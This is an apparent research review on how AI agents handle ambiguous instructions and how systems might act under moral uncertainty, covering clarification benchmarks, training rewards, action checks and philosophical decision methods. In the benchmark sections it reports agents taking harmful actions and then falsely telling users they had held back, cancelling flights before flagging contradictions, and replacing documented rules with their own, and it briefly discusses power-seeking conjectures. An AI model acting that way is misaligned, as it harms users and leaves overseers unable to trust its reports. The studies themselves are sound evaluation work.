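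The agents also took little account of how much harm a mistake could do. Checking with the user is more useful when a mistake would do more harm, so a sensible agent would be more hesitant to send an email than to write a summary. Yet the models held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something, compared with 61.8% of those that only involved a report. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found something similar when it tested five set-ups of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 kinds of task in running and maintaining software. The study separately varied how clear the goal was, how clearly the instruction identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction was unclear about the target, and signs that a mistake would do widespread damage had only a weak effect.

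Some agents notice the problem too late. In one *AgentAbstain* task, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the harmful action and then told the user that it had held back. Where the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already shown it to the agent.

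### How much does asking help?

The simplest way to measure the benefit of asking questions is to give a model the same job with and without the chance to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 software projects based on real Upwork freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. When allowed to ask, the model could put any number of questions to the client before it started work, but none afterwards. A second model played the client and had the full requirements, and a third checked the client's replies. A project counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

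| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of what GPT-5.6 Luna lost because of the missing information, and 52% of what GLM-5.3 Flash lost. The "no questions" figures make guessing look worse than it usually is, because the tests expected particular input and output formats that an agent might have no way to guess. A human client might have accepted a different format.

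Stronger models did better. When they could ask questions, GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the projects, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. Li and colleagues also quizzed each agent on what the client wanted, in a separate run so that the quiz couldn't give hints. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the models got it wrong in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases. Because the instructions told every agent to ask questions, the study measures how well these models ask but provides little evidence of whether they would ask without being told to.

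None of these experiments tests the third option, answering every reading, as the models trained by Saparina and Lapata do. This would often suit a chatbot. The ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's study have about four readings each, which a chatbot could cover in one paragraph. It suits an agent less well, because an agent can't, for example, both pay a bill and reject it.

### When the user doesn't know either

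Real users often lack the complete list of requirements that the client in *SWE-Clar* has. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to make it retry the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so retrying would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, so asking wouldn't help, and the agent has to look at the records.

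Vague instructions seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have worked out 52% from the project itself.

The researchers then built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covered at most two, but an agent could discover the rest from the files or by running the software. They compared agents that had the full requirements with agents that had only the partial instruction. They told some agents in the second group to follow the instruction literally and others to treat it as evidence of what the user needed.

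| Model | Full requirements | Partial, as evidence | Partial, literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 3.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

These figures are the shares of tasks in which the first attempt met all five requirements. The eight strongest models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the individual requirements when they treated the instruction as evidence than when they followed it literally. That supports the idea behind inverse reward design, that a stated goal is evidence of the intended one, but these agents were bad at following up on that evidence. Making them write a plan first didn't help them complete more tasks.

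With three more attempts, each after a complaint from the simulated user, Kimi-K3 reached 59.4% and GPT-5.6-Sol reached 29.7%. The agents often fixed the incident the user had complained about but not its cause. As in *AgentAbstain*, the evidence was often available to the agent. In 25 of the 100 failed runs that the researchers examined, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, the agent never fixed a problem that its own check had displayed.

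### Training models to ask useful questions

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions isn't enough, because it may ask about everything or ask questions that don't help. Two methods from 2026 reward a model for asking questions whose answers are helpful.

In one training question from CIGAsk (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*), the user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the accompanying table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that asks for "more context" only gets the same question again, while one that asks which year the user means can then answer correctly.

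CIGAsk scores the difference between such questions with a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. The copy estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the user's reply:

$$G = \log P(y^* \mid \text{question and reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{question alone})$$

If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, then $G = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the question earns about 0.42. The model also earns up to 1 point for its final answer, depending on how closely the words match the correct one. A last component depends on whether it was right to ask at all:

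| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial documents. GPT-4o simulated the user and had access to the user's intended meaning.

| Method | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
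| Instructions to choose whether to ask | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| The same, plus the reward for useful questions | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus the reward for when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Without training, the model asked for clarification more often when questions were clear than when they were ambiguous. Training it only on the answer made it nearly stop asking. The reward for knowing when to ask accounts for most of the later increase in asking, and the reward for useful clarifying questions improved the resulting answers.

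The fully trained model would still ask more clarifying questions than many users want. Only about 16% of the financial questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 financial questions, it would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary. It asked less often on general trivia, for about 5.6% of questions in one test and 9.4% in another. The reward for when to ask also requires someone to label each training request as clear or ambiguous, and nobody has labelled most real requests.

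In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a separate small model that watches an agent at work and can put questions to the user. They reward it by how much each exchange raises the probability of the user's true goal:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(g \mid x, q, a) - \log P(g \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $g$ is a written statement of the goal, $L$ is its length, $x$ is everything that has happened so far, $q$ is the question and $a$ is the reply. Not asking scores 0, and a question that only adds confusion can score less than 0. During training, the simulated user gives information only in reply to specific questions. If it had also given information in reply to vague questions, the model would have learned that they work just as well.

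The researchers tested this on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, with five different agents. The average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them. This took 1.2 questions per task and hardly any extra steps. A larger but untrained questioner asked more than twice as often and slightly lowered the success rate. When the researchers varied the number of questions allowed, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell. They think needless questions clutter the conversation and distract the agent.

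The gain of 3.7 percentage points is small, partly because these agents struggled with the tasks anyway. One of them succeeded 17.8% of the time with the trained questioner and 18% when it had the user's full goal from the start, so better questions could have added almost nothing more. The test also had only 50 airline tasks, so each one counts for two percentage points.

The two methods use different models for scoring. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training, and its rewards rose steadily. When the CIGAsk researchers tried that, their answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. A weakness of both methods is that they require the right answer in advance. Deng and colleagues' formula also counts every word of the goal equally, so finding out a passenger's middle name could be rewarded as much as finding out which flight to cancel.

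### Tracing actions back to the request

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and check each action before it happens. She and colleagues do this by asking where an action came from, much as a historian traces the provenance of a document. Their program, ProvenanceGuard, checks any action that would change something, in three steps:

1. It checks whether the tool fits the task. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
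2. It checks whether the details come from the user's words or from earlier results. An amount of $300 fails, because nothing in the conversation supports it.
3. It asks a language model whether the conversation supports more than one action. It doesn't reveal what the agent chose, since the model might then just find reasons to agree with it.

If an action fails any of these checks, the program blocks it, and the agent can ask the user instead.

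The researchers tested it with 11 language models as checkers. On 148 recorded runs that contained a bad action, mostly because the request was incomplete, the models missed 44.3% when simply asked for a verdict, 14.7% when the same prompt also explained the idea of provenance, and 2.1% with the step-by-step version. On a set of office tasks, where the errors were more often in the choice of tool or its details, the step-by-step version only reduced the miss rate from 32.4% to 18.7%. It also interrupted fewer of the successful office runs, 13.0% compared with 31.2%. On the 34 runs where any interruption was unnecessary, it did not interrupt significantly more often, but that sample is too small to reveal a modest increase.

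The third check ignores probabilities. On the reserve, it would block the order for feed because fertility control is an equally traceable way to "look after" a herd. As written, the rule would block the order even if the warden almost certainly wanted feed. That is reasonable for large payments but tiresome for bales of feed.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the current approach dates from January 2026 and relies more on principles than on fixed rules, and the company uses the text directly in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider the person's underlying goals and unstated standards. For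 example, a system that read the warden's instructions too literally might ignore a fire because nobody had mentioned fires, while one that read them too liberally might decide that the animals would be better off on another reserve.

The constitution says that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it carries on working, or make choices that are easy to see and reverse. It also says that the moment before a destructive action is usually the best time to stop and check. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in *AgentAbstain* that was better at holding back than at acting, but this doesn't show that the constitution was the reason.

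OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) lists misunderstanding a task as one of the main risks and gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To avoid this, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions "as appropriate". According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version makes stating assumptions and asking questions a guideline, meaning a default that a user's or developer's wishes can override. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents clarifying uncertain details as part of helping users make their own decisions.

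Neither company says how unsure a model should be before it asks for clarification. That is probably wise, because the right threshold depends on the stakes and on how busy the user is, but it leaves the difficult decision of when to ask to the model's judgement.

The documents differ more on ethics. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to spread its confidence over several ethical views instead of adopting a single theory. It allows Claude to reach unusual conclusions in discussion, but asks it to keep a very strong preference for conventional behaviour when it acts. The guidelines that thezvi lists focus more on fairness to the user. They tell the model to take an objective point of view by default and allow it to present any side of a debate.

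### What agents do in real use

The best public data on deployed agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Su and Cardie, by contrast, found that models almost never asked, but they tested older models on trivia, which is very different from coding. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks.

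When Claude Code stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time, and to get approval for an action 11% of the time. When people interrupted the agent, they most often did so to correct it or supply missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions probably supplied information that the agent should have asked for.

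Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. Claude itself sorted the stops by reason. The data also leave out the vague requests that matter most here, those the agent got wrong without the user or the agent noticing.

People supervise the agent differently as they get used to it. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking everything beforehand to watching for problems as it works, which suits mistakes that are easy to see and undo.

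An agent can also understand its instructions but be wrong about its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had acted on a mistaken belief that their surroundings were simulated.

### What planted ambiguity leaves out

Most of these tests start with a clear task and remove something. *ClarEval* (2026), for example, has a language model rewrite clear coding problems to leave out essential details, sometimes including all of the central logic, and then tells the agent to ask about anything missing. This makes scoring easy, because the researchers know what was removed, but it also means that every gap has a correct answer that somebody knows.

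The warden's instruction may have no hidden answer for the system to recover, because "look after" may be vague about how to weigh survival against suffering. Test designers tend to exclude such cases because nobody can score them. Requests to make something look better are among the vaguest instructions, but even *SWE-Clar*, which started from real jobs, left out design work that was hard to judge objectively.

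The simulated users are also unusually easy to work with, since they answer at once, never get tired of questions and don't change their minds. *SWE-Clar* keeps the requirements fixed, using the client's final decision wherever the real client had changed their mind. But in Anthropic's data, 5% of interruptions came from people changing what they wanted partway through. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would do well in the test but could still deliver the wrong thing to those users.

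Errors can also accumulate over long tasks, which involve many small decisions about what the user would want, most of them too minor to ask about. Suppose an agent makes 50 such decisions a day and has a 98% chance of getting each one right. If the errors were independent, it would get all 50 right on only about 36% of days. In practice they wouldn't be independent, since an early misreading affects later decisions. A system that took the warden to mean survival on Monday would buy feed on Tuesday and plan for a bigger herd on Wednesday, and each step would look reasonable given the one before. A benchmark that leaves one gap in the instructions and checks one response can't detect how errors build up across a task.

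## What if the uncertainty is about what is right?

Suppose the reserve's owner tells the system, "Do what is best for them." The owner doesn't know whether survival, suffering or wildness matters most, and wants the system to act on whichever really does, so asking again won't help. More facts won't help either, because the system could know how much pain each antelope feels and how long it will live, and still not know whether a long, hard life is better than a short, easy one.

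Philosophers call a person's degree of belief in a moral theory their credence in it. An act's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. In the reserve example, the three readings of the warden's sentence are now three moral views, and the system's credences in them are still 0.5 for survival, 0.3 for low suffering and 0.2 for wildness.

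### Does moral doubt change what anyone should do?

The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson think that what someone should do may depend on their doubts about ordinary facts, but not on their doubts about morality (cited in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*). On this view, if eating meat is in fact fine, a person who worries that it might be wrong has no moral reason to give it up just to be safe.

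Weatherson distrusts any argument that people should act as if a view were right once they admit that it might be. One such argument starts from Peter Singer's claim that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Giving is permissible whether or not Singer is right, but keeping the money is wrong if he is, so even a small chance that he is right seems to require giving.

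MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, agree that this is too quick, but they think the argument misdescribes the choice. Someone who rejects Singer's view will usually see some reason to spend the money on themselves or their family, so if Singer is wrong, there is a reason not to give. They then estimate how much credence in Singer's view is enough that someone should give. Saving a child's life through charity cost about $3,200 at the time. On the common view, a well-off passer-by should give up that much to save a drowning child, and probably even for a one-in-ten chance of saving the child. This suggests that someone with 10% credence in Singer's view should give. The intuition is weaker when the chance is one in a hundred, so someone with a credence below 1% may be free to keep the money.

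In their main example for hedging, Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters morally and that it doesn't. One option is right if the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, another is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. Susan seems to have good reason to choose the third, just as Jill the doctor had good reason to prescribe the drug she knew was not the best.

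They also describe Sophie, who believes it is wrong to eat a person and isn't sure whether a chicken counts as one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a matter of fact, or about what makes something a person in the moral sense. If these doubts called for different treatment, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which would be very strange.

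A convinced opponent could accept the strangeness. But the instruction "do what is actually right" doesn't help a system that doesn't know what is right, so even a designer who agrees with Harman and Weatherson has to give the system some way of choosing.

### Acting on the most credible view

The simplest method is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence, which on the reserve is survival. But the answer depends on how finely someone divides up the theories. Suppose the system notices that "keep as many alive as possible" could mean the largest number of animals or the largest number of years lived, and gives each version a credence of 0.25. Low suffering, at 0.3, now has the highest credence, although the system is no more convinced of it than before.

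Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the method, propose counting two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people would then have only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. Their example is someone with a credence of 2% in one theory and 1% in each of 98 slightly different versions of another. The method follows the 2% theory even though all 98 versions agree about the choice at hand.

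A better version picks the act that is most likely to be permissible, so its choice doesn't depend on how we count the theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, test it with an example in which Kira is choosing dinner. The pork pie would be best for her own welfare and the lentils worst.

| | Only humans matter (40%) | Vertebrates matter too (30%) | All animals matter (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) | Chance it is permissible |
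|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes | 30% |

Kira would choose the pork pie if she followed her favourite theory, and the clams if she picked the act most likely to be permissible. Neither method accounts for how wrong a wrong choice would be. If only humans matter, Kira loses a little pleasure by eating the lentils. If all animals matter, the other two dishes involve killing creatures whose welfare counts. Newberry and Ord think a method that accounted for these stakes would probably lead her to the lentils, even though they are the least likely of the three dishes to be permissible.

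### Weighing credence against stakes

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, which applies the averaging rule to moral theories instead of interpretations.

| | Theory A (credence 0.9) | Theory B (credence 0.1) | Average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Second act | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

The second act has the higher plain average, 100 to 9, even though the system is 90% sure of a theory on which the first act is better. The last column uses min–max rescaling, which gives each theory a range of 0 to 1, and there the first act scores higher.

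The plain average is right only if a point under theory A is worth the same as a point under theory B. A theory with numerical scores usually settles only the relative sizes of the gaps between acts, and multiplying all its scores by 100 would not change the theory. So nobody can compare the 10 with the 1,000 without an exchange rate between the theories, and the decision depends on that rate. The second act has the higher average if the stakes under theory B are more than nine times those under theory A.

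Finding something that two theories agree about may not fix the exchange rate between them. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism, on which a year of good life is worth the same whoever gets it, and prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more when they go to people who have had less. Both theories imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one more person could seem to be a shared unit. Suppose a drug would give a 16-year-old nine more years. That is worth 9 to a utilitarian. If a prioritarian takes the square root of each person's total years, it is worth √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian point equals nine utilitarian points. For a 64-year-old, the same nine years are worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian point equals nearly 17 utilitarian points. The exchange rate changes with the patient's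 age, so the value of saving one more person isn't a shared unit.

They argue that some other pairs of theories do have a common scale. For those that don't, they recommend rescaling, as one might with ordinary objectives, to give theories with equal credence equal influence. Ted Lockhart had proposed giving every theory the same range from worst to best. They object with a case in which Sophie could lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. She has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose lowest possible score is for forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony, and 1% in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and all wrongs are about equally bad. If the ranges are equal across all possible choices, one lie under the strict theory is as bad as the 10 billion lives of agony under utilitarianism. Lockhart's proposal then implies that Sophie shouldn't lie, even if her credence in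 the strict theory is one in 100 million.

They prefer to equalise the variance, or spread, of the scores. A theory that puts every act at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range, so rescaling shrinks its scores and gives it less power over Sophie's choice. They support this with a result about voting power, which shows that if nobody knows how credence will be divided among the theories, equal variance makes a small increase in credence worth the same for each theory by that theory's own standards.

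If the system applies any of these methods to one decision at a time, it can end up following its favourite theory again. With only two acts and two theories, every measure of spread depends only on the gap between the acts. Rescaling therefore makes the gap equal under both theories, and the system always chooses the act that the more credible theory favours.

To keep some sensitivity to stakes, the system has to divide each theory's scores by the typical gap between acts under that theory, measured over many decisions. Suppose that gap is 10 points under theory A and 20 under theory B. The choice in the table is then of ordinary importance under A, but 50 times as important as usual under B. Weighted by the probability of each theory, the second act wins by 5 (0.1 × 50) to 0.9 (0.9 × 1). If the typical gap under B is 1,000 points instead, the first act wins by 0.9 to 0.1. This method seems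 sensible, but it requires a list of decisions from which to calculate the typical gap, and there is no obvious way to choose them.

### Theories with extreme stakes

Even with an agreed exchange rate, a theory that the system considers very unlikely can dominate the average if its stakes are high enough. Suppose the system gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that an insect matters as much as an antelope, and the reserve has 2,000 antelope and a billion insects. On average, the insects then count for as much as a million antelope, so the system should run the reserve almost entirely for them.

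That conclusion may not be absurd, since there are a lot of insects. But the same arithmetic also lets an implausible theory decide the answer just by assigning large enough numbers. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In an extreme case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has a credence of 99% in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If that theory gives lying a score of minus infinity, lying's average score is minus infinity too, and Doug must let the ten people die.

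Worse, Doug should also have a tiny credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Both acts then have infinitely bad averages, so Doug can't use the rule to choose between them.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that ordinary uncertainty about facts leads to the same problem, such as when there is a small chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They say no wholly satisfactory solution exists, and they expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to be the best for moral uncertainty too. They also suggest that a strict rule against lying may only rank acts, without implying that lying is infinitely worse than anything else. Or the two theories might agree about how bad lying is, in which case saving a life matters infinitely little under the strict theory, and Doug may lie.

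These replies help in Doug's case, where the infinity came from a doubtful translation of a rule into a number, but not with the insects, where every number is finite and the theories count the same thing. A designer could have the system ignore any theory with a credence below some cutoff, but then it would overlook a real moral catastrophe if the true theory fell below the cutoff.

### Bargains and parliaments

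Another approach treats the choice as a negotiation between imaginary supporters of each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a standard solution from the theory of bargaining, due to the mathematician John Nash. The system chooses the act $a$, or the lottery between acts, that maximises

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is the score of act $a$ under theory $i$, $p_i$ is the credence in that theory, and $d_i$ is the score under that theory if the negotiation fails. An act cannot be chosen if its score is below $d_i$ under any theory $i$.

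In the example with scores of 10 and 1,000, suppose failure scores 0 under both theories. The best bargain is a lottery that gives the first act a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance. Changing the 1,000 to a million multiplies the result for every lottery by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. The method therefore needs no exchange rate, and a theory can't gain influence just because its scores are bigger.

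It does need a value for failure, though, and nothing in a single mind corresponds to leaving a negotiation. On the reserve, the choice of that value changes which plan the system picks. Without lotteries, its four options are breeding pens, a vet team, removing the old fences and saving the budget. If failure means leaving the reserve as it is, the system rules out the pens and the vet team because both score below zero on wildness, and it removes the fences. It would do so even if its credence in wildness were one in a million. If failure instead means the worst available plan from each supporter's point of view, the system sends out the vet team.

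Newberry and Ord develop a looser version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the system's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises. They believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. The system actually takes the option with the most votes, which avoids the risk that a lottery picks something almost nobody wanted. Because the delegates are imaginary, they can keep believing in the lottery, which members of a real parliament would soon see through.

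In Kira's case, three groups of delegates strongly oppose pork, one strongly opposes clams, and none strongly opposes lentils, so the parliament would probably settle on the lentils. A weakness of this method is that two people could imagine the same debate and reach different results.

A parliament's decisions can also go in circles. If three theories have equal credence and rank three options in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A system that votes on one choice at a time could then make a series of decisions that every delegate thinks is worse than some other series. Voting on everything at once avoids this but is too complicated to be practical. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that explains why the problem is so hard to avoid. Any method must either let tiny chances of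 enormous stakes determine its decisions, be far too timid about those chances, or produce cycles like this one.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared bargaining with a rescaled average and found that the two often perform similarly. Suppose one act scores 1 under the first of two theories and 0 under the second, another act scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.7 under both. Both methods pick the compromise whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt slightly favoured the average in their 2019 draft, but in the published version they call it an open question which method is better.

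### Learning agents with more than one moral theory

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) implemented some of these ideas in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They trained agents by trial and error on small grids based on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can stand on a switch to divert the trolley towards a bystander. A utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, while a deontological score counts only the harm the agent causes by acting. The designers fixed the credence in each moral theory in advance.

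In one scheme, called Nash voting, a program for each moral theory learns how to use a limited budget of votes for and against actions. The system weights each program's votes by the credence in its theory, adds them up, and takes the winning action. In the basic task, the theory with more credence won regardless of how many people were on the track, because both programs learned to put all their votes on one action. The number of people made some difference when the agent faced two trolleys in a row with a single budget, because a program could then save votes for a more important choice.

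The other scheme, variance voting, prevents strategic voting. It scores each action by its expected long-run value under each theory, rescales the scores so that every theory has the same average variance across situations, and takes the weighted sum. It responded to the number of people even in a single decision.

They also tested a case with a compromise. With $X$ people on the main track, the scores were as follows.

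| | Push a large man onto the track | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If $X$ is 10 and the theories have equal credence, diverting has the best plain average, −1.5. Nash voting essentially never resulted in diverting, because the theory with slightly more credence could always win outright. The programs sometimes compromised when they were trained without information about which opponent they would face. Variance voting regularly resulted in diverting when the credences were similar.

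But variance voting had its own fault, because an option the agent never chose could still change its decision. When Ecoffet and Lehman added an option that sets off a doomsday, which scores −300 by the utilitarian standard and −10 by the deontological one, the agent often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Suppose we rescale the scores for a single decision, with ten people on the main track and one on the other. Without the doomsday option, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding the option stretches the utilitarian scores so much that, after rescaling, the difference between ten people and one is small, and the agent diverts the trolley only if its credence is above about 77%. Nash voting did not have this problem.

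Deleting actions that are worse under every theory would fix this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that it isn't obvious how to extend the fix to harder cases. The University of Oxford's *Moral Uncertainty in Autonomous Agents* announces a talk on their work and the speaker's later paper about fanaticism.

These experiments usefully show that each scheme has a characteristic failure, which is easy to miss in a verbal argument. They offer little guidance on today's language models. Anthropic asks Claude to spread its confidence over several ethical views, but Claude has no table of scores for each view that a voting scheme could use.

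### Principles that can't all hold

Most of these methods assume that each theory can at least rank the outcomes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that no complete ranking is acceptable when a decision affects who will exist. The argument uses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that certain attractive principles about populations contradict each other.

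The original theorems are about people, but we can illustrate one with a herd of antelope. The herd starts with 100 animals, each with a life worth 100 points.

1. Improve those lives to 101 and add 100,000 antelope whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 point each. None of the original animals is worse off and every added life is worth living, so this is no worse.
2. Replace this very unequal herd with an equal one of the same size, at 2 points each. If the number of badly-off antelope was large enough, this is at least as good.
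3. Raise every life in the equal herd to 3 points. This is clearly better.
4. Compare the result with the original 100. A small herd with wonderful lives is at least as good as a herd of any size whose lives are barely worth living.

The first three steps imply that the huge herd is better than the original one, but the last implies that it isn't. A system that ranks all possible herds therefore has to violate at least one of these principles. Learning the ranking from people doesn't avoid the problem, because people who accept all four principles will give the system contradictory answers.

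Eckersley suggests that the system should be uncertain instead, and proves how uncertain it has to be. The system can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, but it must then leave at least two of the four comparisons unranked, because any three settle the fourth. Alternatively, it can assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1, and at least one principle must have a 25% or greater chance of failing. For a circle with $n+1$ steps, that minimum is $1/(n+1)$.

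This doesn't tell the system what to do when it can't rank two actions. Eckersley lists several options, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better action, and concedes that none is ideal. If the system uses probabilities, it could act only when the best action leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

If one theory can't rank two options, the overall ranking can also fail to rank them, even when the system gives that theory very little credence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a theory on which one person's welfare can't be compared with another's. If a system with these credences accepts only conclusions that hold however the missing comparisons are filled in, it can't even conclude that saving a hundred lives is better than curing a different person's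 headache. They avoid this by rescaling each filled-in version of the theory before averaging, which limits its influence, but that brings back the averages that a partial ranking would have replaced.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower other agents, and that uncertain ones won't unless those agents threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has been proved. The second looks doubtful for a system that assigns probabilities to objectives and averages over them, since in any single choice it acts as if it had one fixed objective that combines them all. Turner's results on power-seeking also suggest that control over the future serves most objectives, so uncertainty about which objective is right needn't make control less attractive. A system that doesn't average is harder to assess, because its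 behaviour depends on how it handles pairs of options it can't rank.

### Dividing the budget among moral views

People who give to charity often respond to moral doubt by splitting their money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a rule that gives each charity a share equal to the donor's credence in the moral theories that recommend it. They note that philanthropists already give away billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it.

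Maximising expected choiceworthiness, like averaging over ordinary objectives, generally supports a split only when returns diminish. Nash bargaining can recommend a split in proportion to credence even when returns don't diminish, but it rates that split no higher than a lottery for the whole sum with odds in the same proportion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation between poverty and animal welfare would be just as happy to toss a coin for it. If they are right, bargaining recommends the split these people want, but not for the reason they want it.

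*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives imaginary supporters of each theory a share of the resources and then has them bargain. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd) also starts with a distribution and allows trade. If value is proportional to spending, a split without trade gives supporters of survival, low suffering and wildness 50%, 30% and 20% of what the whole budget would have achieved for them. With square-root returns, they get 71%, 55% and 45%, but a view with a credence of 1% would get only 10%. So division alone gives everyone most of what they want only if value levels off very quickly as spending rises.

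Trade between moral theories can do much better when it covers several choices at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has two choices to make and is equally unsure between two theories. She can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people, and she can kill one person or let two die. Supporters of the first theory care mostly about extinction, and slightly prefer killing one to letting two die. Supporters of the second care mostly that she doesn't kill, and slightly prefer helping the homeless. Under each theory, the combined results of her choices score from −10 to 10. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the average score is 0 under both theories. If she bargains over them together, she gives the money to reduce extinction risk and doesn't kill. That scores 9 under both theories, 95% of the way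 from the worst result to the best.

This works because the two sides care most about different things. But on the reserve, they may care about the same animals in opposite ways. A supporter of survival who gets half the land might fill it with a large, hungry herd, and a supporter of low suffering would still care about those antelope.

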